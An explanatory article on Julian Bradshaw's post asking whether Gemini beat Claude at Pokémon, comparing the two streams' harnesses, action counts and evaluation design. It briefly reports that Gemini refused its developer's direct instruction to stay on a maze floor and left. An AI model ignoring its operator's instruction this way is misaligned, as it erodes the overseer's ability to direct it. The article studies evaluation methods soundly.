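# Julian Bradshaw's "Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?"

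## The post and the two playthroughs it compares

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* is a post that Julian Bradshaw published on 19 April 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write a great deal about artificial intelligence. Two language models were then playing Pokémon games live on the streaming site Twitch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, was on Pokémon Red. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was on Pokémon Blue, and a long way ahead. Bradshaw's answer to the title question was that nobody could tell, because the two playthroughs ran under conditions too different for a direct comparison. (Both games did end in victory: Gemini's on 2 May 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, and a later Claude's after more than a year of attempts, according to *On getting unstuck*.)

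Pokémon Red and Blue date from 1996. The player walks a character around a map of towns, roads and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight. TechRadar's *I’m a massive Pokémon fan, and now I’m obsessed with AI models* explains that eight gym leaders each award a badge to a player who beats them, and that a player with all eight badges can take on the Elite Four, the series of battles that ends the game. The number of badges is therefore a quick measure of progress. Claude played one version and Gemini the other, but this hardly matters, because the only substantive difference Bradshaw found is that a few Pokémon appear in just one of them.

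### How a language model plays a Game Boy game

A language model takes in text, and in these two cases pictures, and produces text. To play Pokémon, it needs a program that shows it the game, turns its replies into button presses and stores its notes. This program is called the harness, though many writers call it a scaffold.

Joel Zhang, the software engineer behind the Gemini stream, describes how it works in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's About page. His program runs the game in an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy). It takes a screenshot, lays a grid over it, and sends it to the model with facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position. The model reasons about what to do and replies with a button press. The program carries it out, waits for the game to update, and takes the next screenshot. Claude's stream worked in broadly the same way, though the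 two programs gave their models different information and tools.

Each pass through this cycle is one action, and it is slow. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes Claude writing a paragraph of text before each move. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so if the character walks into a tree, Claude can only work that out from the next one. The screenshots are also hard for the model to interpret. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, put working out what the pixels mean first among a language model's difficulties with games.

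Anthropic had not trained Claude specifically on this game. According to Engadget, the model knew some general facts, such as the gym leaders' names and order, but had none of the extensive practice that specialised game-playing systems get. This lack of training makes the exercise interesting. A program can easily beat Pokémon by following a fixed route, but David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the Claude stream, pointed out that giving Claude such a route would only have tested how well it follows instructions.

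### From side project to contest

Hershey began the project around June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how the model handled a very long task. He took part of the idea from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which more than a million people controlled one game of Pokémon Red by typing commands. Early on, Claude leaving the first house was news inside the company. Hershey tried the game again with each new model. The Information reported that he could not get the game going at all with the older 3.0 Sonnet, but that 3.5 Sonnet gave him "glimmers of hope".

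Anthropic then advertised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress through Pokémon Red in *Claude's extended thinking* (24 February 2025), which plotted the game milestones several Claude models reached against the number of actions they took. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the starting house, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders, the third of them Lt. Surge in Vermilion City, as Futurism noted. Anthropic attributed 3.7 Sonnet's progress to its readiness to try several strategies and question its earlier assumptions.

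Bradshaw watched the livestream that followed and was much less impressed. In a March 2025 post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, he accepted Anthropic's chart as believable but pointed out that its horizontal axis showed Claude taking about 35,000 actions to earn three badges. Each action could involve several paragraphs of reasoning. At the live run's pace of about 12,000 actions in 48 hours, earning those badges would take about 140 hours, while he wrote that an average person finishes the whole game in 26.

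Bradshaw described some odd failures. On the stream's second attempt, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels between the first and second badges. That attempt ended at 35,000 actions and two badges because Claude kept walking the same circuit of buildings and never spoke to Bill, a character the player has to talk to before the story moves on. On the third attempt, a lost battle sent the character back to a point before the cave, and Claude deleted its notes on the route because it wrongly believed it had already got through. Bradshaw thought Claude reasoned well over short stretches, such as a single battle. He blamed its failures on poor memory and weak "executive function", meaning the ability to hold several goals, rank them and notice when one has stopped making sense. Overall, he judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would.

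The longest argument under the post was about that six-year-old. One commenter recalled playing Red at eight or nine and failing to leave the first room, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet had also failed. To leave, the player has to stand on the carpet and press down, but nothing on the screen makes this obvious. The makers redrew the carpet in a later remake. Other players had told similar stories online, of mistaking a forest exit for a wall, or of deleting a saved game after one defeat because they thought they had lost. The commenter argued that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles, and get past them by asking someone or searching the internet, which Claude could not do.

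Critics also objected to the 26-hour figure because it comes from a website where players log their own times, which leaves out people who gave up. Bradshaw agreed that this skews the figure towards keen gamers, but replied that they are a tolerable comparison because Claude was at least committed to finishing and had read a great deal about Pokémon. He added that a stuck child tries something new sooner than Claude does.

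The commenter was right to question the comparison, since nobody had given a six-year-old the same test and the 26-hour figure is rough. But the player in the carpet story lacks a piece of information, whereas in much of what Bradshaw described, Claude had the information, sometimes in its own notes, and went back to the same wall anyway. The gap is also too large for a rough human average to explain. At 140 hours Claude had three of the eight badges, and a human who needed four times the logged average would have finished the game by then. The commenter later conceded that they would have had little objection to "worse than a 9 year old", and suggested treating vision as a weakness separate from memory and planning. By April Bradshaw was leaning that way too, and suspected that poor reading of the screen might be the main obstacle for both models.

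Zhang, who has no affiliation with Google, started the Gemini stream on 28 March 2025. He chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red, and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he remembered playing. On 18 April Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product side of Google's AI Studio, posted that Gemini had just earned its fifth badge and that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". TechRadar reproduced the message in full. The post's badge count is right, since Claude's best result at that point was the third badge, in Vermilion City. Taken literally, the post compares how far each model had got, and it includes the most important caveat, that the harnesses differed.

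### What the numbers of 19 April measure

Bradshaw wrote a day after Kilpatrick and put Gemini nearly twice as far through the game as Claude. Gemini's action counter was at about 68,000 and Claude's at about 215,000, so Gemini appeared to be clearly ahead, having gone much further in about a third as many actions.

Both parts of that claim are less certain than they look, starting with the distance. Anthropic's chart showed actions on the horizontal axis, Google's appears to have shown hours, and the vertical scales also differed, so Bradshaw could only line them up roughly. Five badges against three is a factor of 1.7, which fits his estimate. But badges are not evenly spaced, so a player who is "twice as far" may have done much more or less than twice the work. Claude's second attempt, for example, lasted about 140 hours at the pace Bradshaw worked out in March, and it spent 78 of them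 in the cave between the first and second badges.

A bigger problem with the action counts is that Claude's total includes a long period when it was more or less stuck. In a footnote, Bradshaw mentioned that Claude had obtained HM05 Flash, an item that teaches a Pokémon to light up dark caves, at about 118,000 actions. That was almost three weeks, or some 500 hours, before he wrote, and Claude had made no progress worth recording since. The remaining 97,000 or so of its 215,000 actions, or 45 per cent, show that Claude was bad at getting unstuck, but including them overstates how many actions it needed to get as far as it had.

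Gemini's action count, by contrast, is too low. Zhang told Bradshaw that the timer and action counter on its stream were not running for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the timer but not the action counter, because no one knew exactly how many actions were missing. The recorded part of the run averaged about 150 actions an hour. If the opening went at the same rate, some 7,000 actions are missing and the true total was closer to 75,000.

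| What the count covers | Claude | Gemini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded totals on 19 April | 215,000 | 68,000 | 3.2 to 1 |
| With an estimate for Gemini's first 48 hours | 215,000 | 75,000 | 2.9 to 1 |
| The same, with Claude's count stopped at Flash | 118,000 | 75,000 | 1.6 to 1 |

The last row is misleading because it compares Claude's action count at Flash with Gemini's at a point well beyond it. Gemini presumably picked up Flash earlier, in fewer than 75,000 actions, in which case the ratio at that milestone is higher than 1.6, possibly higher than 3.2. A better comparison would use the number of actions each model needed to reach each milestone. If a model has not reached the next milestone, its count so far is only a lower bound. Google later used that convention in a chart of different Gemini models in the same harness, marking the place where a run stopped as a lower bound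 on the time to the next milestone. For Zhang's first run, the one Bradshaw was writing about, Google charted the milestones in hours; the chart by actions covers a second run that began in May.

The same milestone can take very different amounts of work to reach. By Google's account, to use Flash Gemini had to catch ten Pokémon, go back across the map to find the aide who hands over the item, catch a Pikachu that could learn the move, swap it into the team and teach it the move. A player who happens to have ten Pokémon already, and a suitable one on the team, gets there much faster without being any better at the game.

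The two playthroughs may also count actions differently. Google counted each sequence of button presses Gemini sent as one action, and warned that other Pokémon-playing systems may send a different number of presses per action or define an action differently. Engadget described Claude's turn as a paragraph of text followed by a single press, though the same article also mentions a few inputs between looks at the screen. Zhang's About page describes one press per cycle, which doesn't quite match Google's account of his harness. These differences could greatly affect the action counts. If one harness lets a model send five steps at once and the other lets it send only one, crossing the same room takes five times as many actions in the second, whichever model is playing.

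Google advised reading action counts together with time or cost, and its main chart uses hours for that reason. Hours can also distort the comparison, because a model that answers faster looks better. Claude took about 250 actions an hour in early March and about 190 during the weeks it was stuck, which implies that it reached Flash somewhere between 470 and 620 hours into the run. Gemini had its fifth badge after about 485 hours. Measured in hours, Gemini was still clearly ahead in April 2025, but Claude had taken about as long to reach Flash as Gemini had taken to get its fifth badge, so the threefold difference in effort largely disappears.

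## How the two harnesses worked

At the start of each turn, Claude's harness put together one long message. *claude plays pokemon*, an analysis of the stream as it first ran, says the message contained descriptions of the tools Claude could use, the system prompt (a fixed set of instructions), Claude's own notes, a summary of earlier play and the record of recent turns. Claude then chose a tool. If it chose the emulator tool, it sent a list of buttons, such as up, up, right, A, so one action could include more than the single press Engadget described. The harness sent back the next screenshot with facts read from the game's memory (RAM data), checked whether the record of recent turns had grown too long, and saved everything.

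According to Google, Gemini's system prompt explained that it was playing Pokémon Blue and had to beat the game, described how the harness turned the picture into text, and gave a few general tips. Claude's prompt was mostly advice on using the tools, with some reminders, including one not to trust its own knowledge of the game.

In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw listed eight features that both harnesses had. Each model got a system prompt with real advice on how to play, screenshots with extra information drawn on top, RAM data, a way to save text for planning, a tool that turned its text into button presses, and a tool for finding routes. Each harness also periodically summarised the record of play and ran a critic, a second instance of the model that reviewed the player's recent actions and tried to help when it got stuck. The two harnesses implemented several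 of these features in very different ways.

### What each model saw

Claude's screenshot had a coordinate grid, with impassable tiles marked in red and walkable tiles in cyan. The accompanying text listed the character's location, money, badges and items, and each Pokémon's level, health and moves.

Without the coloured marks, the models kept trying to walk through walls and tables, according to *Research Notes*, a write-up by an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's who ran several models on Pokémon Red. Even with the marks, a model would mistake a patch of open ground for a building and pace up and down looking for its door. Claude once wrote in its notes that it was outside the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, when it was outside a different house. It also once overruled the text, deciding that the gym in Cerulean City was a different building and that the game's memory must be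 wrong.

Gemini got more detailed text labels than Claude and, most importantly, a map in text form. The map started blank and filled in as Gemini explored. According to Google, each explored tile had its coordinates, type (ground, water, grass and so on), the number of times Gemini had visited it, and a label if it led to another area. This gave Gemini an accurate map of everywhere it had been, while Claude's marks covered only the current screen. The pictures also differed by June at the latest, when Zhang's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, mentioned a patch that redrew the game in the style of the next generation of Pokémon games.

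One of these labels, "cuttable", may explain a good part of Gemini's lead. *Research Notes* attributes the failure of Claude's April run to poor vision. Claude had to cut down a particular tree to make progress, but couldn't tell it from the ordinary trees around it, although it had managed with an isolated tree earlier. The friend wondered whether Gemini had got further only because it could see the difference. But the harness read the "cuttable" label from the game's memory and put it on Gemini's map. If Zhang had already added that label when Gemini reached the tree, Gemini didn't need to recognise the tree, and its advantage there came from the harness.

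Gemini may not have needed the pictures for much else either. Zhang removed all images for one stretch of the game, and Google reports that Gemini played roughly as well as before. This is a weak test, because Google gives no figures and doesn't say which stretch it was, and images matter much less in battles than in a cave. Still, the result fits Google's admission that Gemini struggled to use the raw pixels and that the harness had to put the necessary information into text. Removing the images would probably have hurt Claude more, since the marks showing where it could walk were drawn on them.

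The test also showed that poor vision, which Bradshaw suspected was the main obstacle for both models, can't have been the whole problem. Zhang's harness had largely made up for Gemini's poor vision, but Gemini still got badly lost.

### How each model got around

Claude's navigator was an ordinary program. Claude named a tile on the screen, and the navigator calculated the shortest walkable route from the game's tile data and pressed the buttons. If it found no route, it returned an error message.

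Gemini had no such program. It could plan a route itself and enter the button presses. From 14 April, it could also call the pathfinder, a second instance of Gemini used only to work out routes. The pathfinder received the map as text and imitated a search algorithm by reasoning through it. In April, the stream's chat command listed the algorithm as breadth-first search, which starts at the character's tile and marks every tile one step away, then two steps away, and so on, skipping blocked and already marked tiles. When the search reaches the destination, tracing the marks back gives a shortest route. By the summer, Zhang was letting the model choose its own method, and Google adds that the prompt included an instruction to check the route against the map.

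Bradshaw thought Claude's navigation tool was arguably better than Gemini's, because it reliably took the character to any valid tile Claude picked on the screen, while Gemini mostly had to steer the character itself. A commenter argued that Gemini's was better because its pathfinder could plan a route halfway across the map, whereas Claude's tool reached only tiles on the screen, so Claude still needed some idea of where to go.

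If a wall stands between the character and a door it needs to reach, and the wall ends within the screen, Claude's tool is better. Claude picks the tile in front of the door, and the program walks the character around the wall without a mistake. Gemini's pathfinder could find the same route, but it would have to work it out by reasoning and might get it wrong.

If the only gap in the wall were twenty tiles to the north, Claude couldn't see it, because a Game Boy screen is ten tiles wide and nine high. Claude could see the door, but no route on the screen would lead to it. It would have to decide to walk away from the door, repeatedly pick a tile at the top of the screen, and keep remembering why it was going north. Claude was bad at this, and in Mt. Moon, Bradshaw had watched it inch along solid walls looking for exits and take a wrong route because it was closer than the right one.

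Gemini's pathfinder could solve the longer version in a single call if Gemini had already explored the way round. Otherwise, Gemini had to find the gap by exploring, because the harness did not let the pathfinder plan routes through unexplored tiles. Its map did show which parts it had not yet tried.

So Bradshaw was right about short walks, but the commenter was right about long ones, which matter more because the places that took Claude days, such as Mt. Moon, were much larger than one screen. *Research Notes* also gives the commenter some support. The friend found that Claude rarely used a similar navigation tool, and that the tool only occasionally got it past a small obstacle.

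The two tools also depended on the model to different degrees. Claude's navigator would have calculated the same route whichever model called it, but the pathfinder was only as good as Gemini's reasoning. Google says the pathfinder often worked through more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, couldn't find routes of similar length and often missed simpler ones. So the pathfinder helped partly by drawing on Gemini's own ability. Gemini also had to decide when to call it, and sometimes failed to do so for long stretches when its Pokémon were close to fainting and its reasoning became fixated on healing or escape.

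### The maze in the Rocket Hideout

Zhang added the pathfinder while Gemini was stuck in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base. Its third basement floor, B3F, is a maze of spinner tiles, which slide the character in a fixed direction. According to Google, the maze was so hard for Gemini because the staircase it needed was nearby, to the south, but could only be reached by going the long way round. Gemini had trouble with several puzzles like this, where the goal looks close but the solution starts by moving away from it.

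Gemini got so confused that Zhang told it directly to stay on B3F and solve the maze. Gemini refused and left the floor. On 14 April Zhang gave it the pathfinder, and Gemini solved the maze. Google later reported that the pathfinder could solve this maze in one attempt.

This is good evidence of how much a harness can matter, because the model and the maze stayed the same while the tools changed. It is only one episode, and Gemini might have stumbled through eventually, but Google's later report makes luck an unlikely explanation. Gemini could evidently do the reasoning the maze required, but it didn't while playing turn by turn, even when Zhang told it what to work on. It planned the whole detour at once when prompted in a separate call for only a route.

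But the pathfinder doesn't explain how Gemini first got ahead of Claude. Zhang added it 17 days into the stream, and the Rocket Hideout comes later in the game than anything Claude had reached. The text map is a more likely explanation, but neither Zhang's About page nor Google's report gives the date he added the map.

### What each model remembered

A language model remembers nothing from earlier turns except what the harness sends it again, and the full record soon becomes too long to send. Claude could take in 200,000 tokens at a time and Gemini more than a million, but Google noticed that Gemini tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans when the record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Both harnesses therefore replaced old turns with summaries.

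When Claude's record reached a set length, the harness asked Claude to summarise recent events, deleted the record and put the summary at the start of a new one. It kept Claude's notes. At first these had four sections, for current status, progress, objectives and inventory, and Claude could add, edit or delete entries. After the second attempt Hershey introduced separate short-term and long-term files, which Claude could also archive. The critic reviewed the notes after each summary and pointed out contradictions, outdated entries and gaps. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Hershey, says the record held 30 messages and the notes up to 8,000 tokens. If those figures are right, Claude had a much shorter record of recent play than Gemini, whose harness produced a summary every 100 turns.

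Gemini had no such notebook. In June, Zhang still listed letting it write down important things as a possible improvement. Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus several lesser ones for things like exploration and the make-up of its team. The harness compressed its summaries again every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, the critic reviewed Gemini's recent play and pointed out errors. By June the critic was also suggesting what to do next, based on the model's knowledge of the game from training, though Zhang warned that this advice was often wrong.

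The most important difference was that Gemini's harness mapped the game for it. The harness copied each explored tile from the game's memory, so the map was reliable even when Gemini was wrong about where things were. Claude had to describe places in its own words, and when it misread the screen, the mistake went into its notes.

Mistakes like this could last for days. According to *Research Notes*, Claude marked a house in Cerulean City as explored without seeing the back half, and for days it failed to find the exit there that it needed. Some turns after a search like this, the harness deletes the record of it and leaves only Claude's note, which doesn't show that Claude missed part of the house. Claude then rules the house out when it plans, searches everywhere else, and repeats the error in its next summary. Each failure elsewhere makes the problem look harder but doesn't show that the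 note is wrong.

A commenter under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* described a worse case. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. The roads on both sides of Mt. Moon are called Route 4, so Claude concluded that it could reach the city without going through the cave. When it wandered into the cave anyway and got close to the far exit, it deliberately let its whole team faint, which sent it back to the entrance, where it kept looking for a road that did not exist. Claude took about 69 hours to get past the area. The same commenter described the notes from the end of an earlier attempt as almost entirely false.

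Even accurate notes didn't always help, since Claude would go back to a wall it had already ruled out in its notes. It also tended to return to the places that appeared most often in its notes, which made new places harder to find.

Gemini had the same trouble with its goals and summaries. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Google calls this "context poisoning". Once a false belief has spread through the goals and summaries, correcting it in one place doesn't remove it from the others. Claude's prompt included a warning against relying on prior knowledge of the game. Zhang gave Gemini a similar instruction only in the second run, which began in May. Google thinks the instruction prevented some of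 these errors, though it may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge.

The critics were supposed to catch false beliefs, and sometimes they did. Claude finally got through Mt. Moon after its critic recognised that it was going in circles. But a critic that reads the same false notes can also accept them. Google says the critic caused some of Gemini's fixations. In the friend's experiments, the critic occasionally picked up a false belief and repeated it, though it helped more often than it hurt.

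Note-taking has improved since then. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, kept a file of lessons from its failures, including exactly which stretch of a wall it had found to be solid.

### What was in place on 19 April

Most of the detailed descriptions of Gemini's harness date from June and July 2025, after Zhang had finished his first run and settled the design. Bradshaw confirms that Gemini had the text map, the pathfinder, the summaries and the critic by 19 April, but doesn't say how often the summaries and the critic ran, or whether the map already showed tile types and visit counts. The post's screenshot of Gemini's view was a week old, and Bradshaw notes that the display had been changing.

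Gemini's harness definitely lacked the boulder puzzle strategist in April. The strategist was another instance of Gemini, with a prompt for puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Zhang added it in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there by itself and then slowed down. On 19 April Gemini had five badges and was still far from that cave. Google says Gemini wrote most of the prompts for both the strategist and the pathfinder, so by July even the division between the model's work and the developer's was not entirely clear.

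Claude's harness is also hard to date. *claude plays pokemon* describes the first version and says that Hershey seems to have changed the tools, and probably the prompts, since then. As far as its author knows, the stream never showed the system prompt.

As far as Bradshaw could tell, neither developer had released the full code. Hershey had published a stripped-down version of his, which the friend built on. Another basic harness, from the company Morph Labs, was apparently a recreation made for a programming event. Google later published a diagram and a description of Zhang's design. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Continual Harness* that a person kept refining the Gemini harness during the experiments. But none of these accounts lists which version was running when Gemini earned each of its five badges.

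## Why the post names no winner

Two models and two harnesses make four possible combinations. By 19 April 2025 the streams had covered only two of them.

| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 badges | no run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no run | 5 badges |

Bradshaw drew no such table, but it captures his argument in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* Moving from one filled cell to the other changes the model and the harness together, so either could have produced the two-badge lead. Suppose someone had put Claude in Gemini's harness and it had earned x badges. The lead then splits into two parts:

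5 − 3 = (5 − x) + (x − 3)

Here x is the score Claude would get in Gemini's harness, so 5 − x is the difference between the two models in the same harness, and x − 3 is what Claude gains from the change of harness. If x were 3, the harness would not have helped Claude, and Gemini's whole lead would come from the model. If x were 5, the models would be level. If x were 6, Claude would be the better player in that harness. The scores Bradshaw had are consistent with all three values.

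The post leaves the question open rather than finding the models equal. Gemini may well have been better, even much better, but its lead is weak evidence for that as long as the harness alone could plausibly have produced it.

Running one model in the other's harness would show which is better only in that harness. For example, if Gemini's real advantage was keeping track of where it had been, Claude might match it in Gemini's harness, which supplied a map, but do worse than Gemini in Claude's harness, which didn't.

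Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since measured similar effects in software repair. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, they say the smallest valid design tests two models in each of two harnesses. They tested three models in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 55 per cent to 52.5 in the simplest harness but lost by 63.5 to 65.5 in the fullest. They counted six such reversals in nine comparisons. However, three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one extra success in 200 attempts, and the researchers had deliberately chosen models of similar ability.

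*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with each of four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. But the harness doesn't always matter more than the model. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers eight models and four harnesses, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. That calculation gives each model and each harness one average effect, so it can't detect reversals in ranking, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the harness explains most of any lead. None of these tests involved Pokémon. A large harness effect is easy to believe there, since only one of the two models had a map, but nobody had measured it when Bradshaw wrote.

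### A harness that changed during the run

Joel Zhang kept changing his harness while Gemini played, so Gemini earned its five badges across a series of different harnesses rather than in a single test. Bradshaw said outright that this tainted the result.

Zhang made many of the changes in response to problems Gemini was having. He added the pathfinder while Gemini was stuck in the Rocket Hideout. He also edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because he noticed that it imagined things when it did. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* adds that he limited its use of escape items and corrected glitches. Changes like these might help any model anywhere in the game, but Gemini got them just when it needed them. The latest version also may not have got through the earlier parts of the game, since a change that helps in one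 maze could hurt in another that Gemini had already passed.

On his About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang denied that any of this was cheating. He wrote that his interventions were meant to improve Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave it no walkthroughs or instructions for particular places such as Mt. Moon. He admitted one exception, which was telling Gemini that it had to talk to one of the gang's members twice to get the Lift Key, which works the lift in the Rocket Hideout. He regarded the need to talk twice as a bug, which the game's makers fixed in the later Pokémon Yellow.

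The hint was small, but it could have saved Gemini a lot of time. Claude's second attempt ended because Claude never talked to Bill, and nobody told it to. The cases differ somewhat because talking to Bill is an ordinary part of the game, but both show how much can depend on one conversation. Zhang's order to stay on the maze floor of the Rocket Hideout looks like a second specific hint, though Gemini ignored it.

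Zhang also pointed out that Claude's setup had been refined in a similar way before its stream began, while his viewers watched him develop Gemini's live. Hershey told Engadget that he spent "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" to get Claude out of the house and as far as Professor Oak, the character who starts the player's journey. Both harnesses therefore reflect lessons from earlier failures. Zhang's defence is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't make the two runs comparable, because Gemini kept its badges whenever Zhang made an improvement, while Claude started the game again when Hershey improved its notes after its second attempt.

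He set stricter rules for his second run, which began in May. He would intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, which might take weeks to establish. If he then had to improve the harness, he would restart the game.

### One run each

Bradshaw also objects that each model had only one main run, and much of the progress in a run depends on luck. This would be a problem even if the harnesses had been identical. Gemini had just failed the Safari Zone, a park where the player can take only a limited number of steps, because its inventory was too full to pick up an item it needed. This wasn't purely bad luck, since keeping some space free is part of playing well, but a model that manages its inventory carelessly will run into trouble in some runs and not in others.

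He also wrote that Claude's time in Mt. Moon had varied wildly between attempts, depending on how it happened to wander. He gave no figures, and the two times known from March, 78 hours and about 69, are close. Claude's badge counts are better evidence that runs vary by chance. After about 35,000 actions, Claude had three badges in the run Anthropic charted and two in the second attempt on the stream. The model was the same and the harness was presumably similar, so chance can apparently make a difference of one badge, compared with Gemini's lead of two.

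Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and take perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models. Gemini hadn't finished the game when he wrote this, but its first complete run is consistent with his estimate. That run took 813 hours, according to Console & PC Gaming, so ten like it, one after another, would take 8,130 hours, or about 339 days. Averaging ten runs reduces the random error to about a third of that for a single run (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Ten runs in each of the four cells would take 40 × 813 hours, or about 3.7 years.

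The runs could happen at the same time, however. Ten copies of the game running side by side would take about five weeks, for the same total cost. The runs could also stop at the third or fourth badge, since a comparison doesn't require beating the Elite Four. Money was probably the bigger obstacle for an independent developer, though Google and Anthropic could have afforded such a test. Bradshaw thought Zhang had likely spent a substantial amount of his own money, although stream viewers told Bradshaw that Google may have helped.

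### What the developers thought

Zhang asked people not to treat his stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. On 16 April a Reddit user asked him why Gemini had been so much more successful, and he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." Bradshaw mostly agreed with that explanation.

The two developers also had different aims. Zhang thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. Bradshaw quotes Hershey as saying that he had tried not to "hyper engineer" his harness and that it would be trivial to build a program that used Claude and played better. Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to give the model as little preparation or guidance as possible. Given these aims, Zhang's harness would probably have got further even if both had been running the same model.

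Zhang knew his own harness better than anyone, so his opinion deserves some weight. But "better framework" is also praise for his own work, and it is a guess about a test that had not yet been run. In June, he was still planning to try Claude or OpenAI's o3 in his harness.

Bradshaw watched both streams and thought the models were much alike. In his view, both reasoned well over short stretches and in self-contained situations such as battles, but were easily distracted, lost and confused. He called these impressions "vibes" and admitted that the models were hard to judge because they were shown different things. For example, a viewer who sees Claude walk into the same wall again can't tell whether it would have done so with Gemini's map.

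### How much help is fair

Besides equal conditions, Bradshaw wanted models to manage Pokémon mostly on their own, without specialised tools. He wrote that a good benchmark requires this, because with too much help the test is hardly about the model any more. He also would not be impressed while moderate progress took tens of thousands of mostly wasted steps, and he joked in a footnote about how heavy the goalposts were.

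Software built or trained to beat the game could already do so, so finishing it was never the point in itself. A small neural network had beaten Pokémon Red that February, trained by trial and error with rewards its developers had tailored to particular places in the game. A commenter mentioned PokeBotBad, a conventional program that finished in under two hours in 2017.

Giving two models the same harness makes the comparison fair, but it shows little if the harness helps so much that both finish easily. Too little help is also a problem, because a test that every model fails can't rank them. Bradshaw reported that without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. The right amount of help therefore depends on the models and has to shrink as they improve. Hershey expected something like this when he told Engadget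 that a slightly better Claude might beat the game, and that the benchmark would then be less interesting.

Zhang didn't consider Gemini's map cheating, because people naturally form a mental map as they play and current models can't. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well a model plays when something makes up for its poor sense of place. But Claude had the same weakness and no such map. Gemini's map was also more accurate than a person's mental map, since people have to rely on what they see and remember, and sometimes get it wrong.

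One commenter thought the existing contest was more about one programmer's skill at building harnesses, and suggested letting each model build its own. The model would get the game, an emulator and programming tools, and would have to review its own play and work around its limitations. Bradshaw replied that a model would probably manage this sooner than it would learn to play like a human, but that current models couldn't do it yet. They didn't seem to understand their own flaws, although nobody had prompted them to look for any. He added that Gemini had written much of the code for its harness, but only by following instructions. The commenter still thought the test was worth setting up, to see when models began to succeed.

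The proposal would remove much of the problem with the table. If both models started with the same tools, a harness would count as part of the performance of the model that built it, and nobody would need to separate the two. But the proposal would also test programming, so a model could win without being the better player in any given harness.

### Whether anyone had claimed a win

The sharpest criticism under the post was that it attacked a straw man. The commenter had seen nobody call the streams a rigorous test, since the streams were obviously for fun. They argued that getting so far with a fairly light harness was still a win for Gemini, and that expecting everyone to use something like Claude's harness, which wasn't public and had left Claude hopelessly stuck, was gatekeeping.

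The commenter was right that Kilpatrick's message compared progress and mentioned the harnesses. But people were also using the streams to rank the models. TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon* reported on a viral post claiming that Gemini had surpassed Claude at the game. Bradshaw never denied that Gemini had got much further, and he didn't ask anyone to adopt Claude's harness. "Fairly light" understates a harness with a map, a pathfinder and a critic.

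The commenter is right about the combination of model and harness. Gemini in Zhang's harness had got further than Claude in Hershey's, and that comparison is what matters to someone who only wants a system that plays Pokémon. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction. It recommends using several harnesses to judge a model, but accepts the harness as part of the test when people will use the whole system. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that improving a harness is a real gain, but insist that anyone who reads the scores as a ranking of models needs to know which harnesses produced them.

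Press coverage mostly agreed with Bradshaw. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* recommended his post and repeated its conclusion, although by then Gemini had all eight badges and Claude was back in Mt. Moon after a restart. After Gemini won, The Decoder emphasised the technical support it had received and called it unclear whether Gemini could have won with less.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to later Pokémon runs, which differed in their games and measures of success as well as their harnesses. They thought nobody could say, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. They had a reason to stress the problem because they were introducing their own standardised benchmark, but one of them works at Google DeepMind, whose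 model had benefited from the publicity.

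## What same-harness tests and later playthroughs showed

By December 2025, nobody had run rival models through a whole Pokémon game in the same harness. Doing so took too long and cost too much, and the developers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each had free use of only one company's models. But several people have tested different models in one harness on the opening part of a game, and the Claude and Gemini streams both continued until their models won.

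### Tests in a single harness

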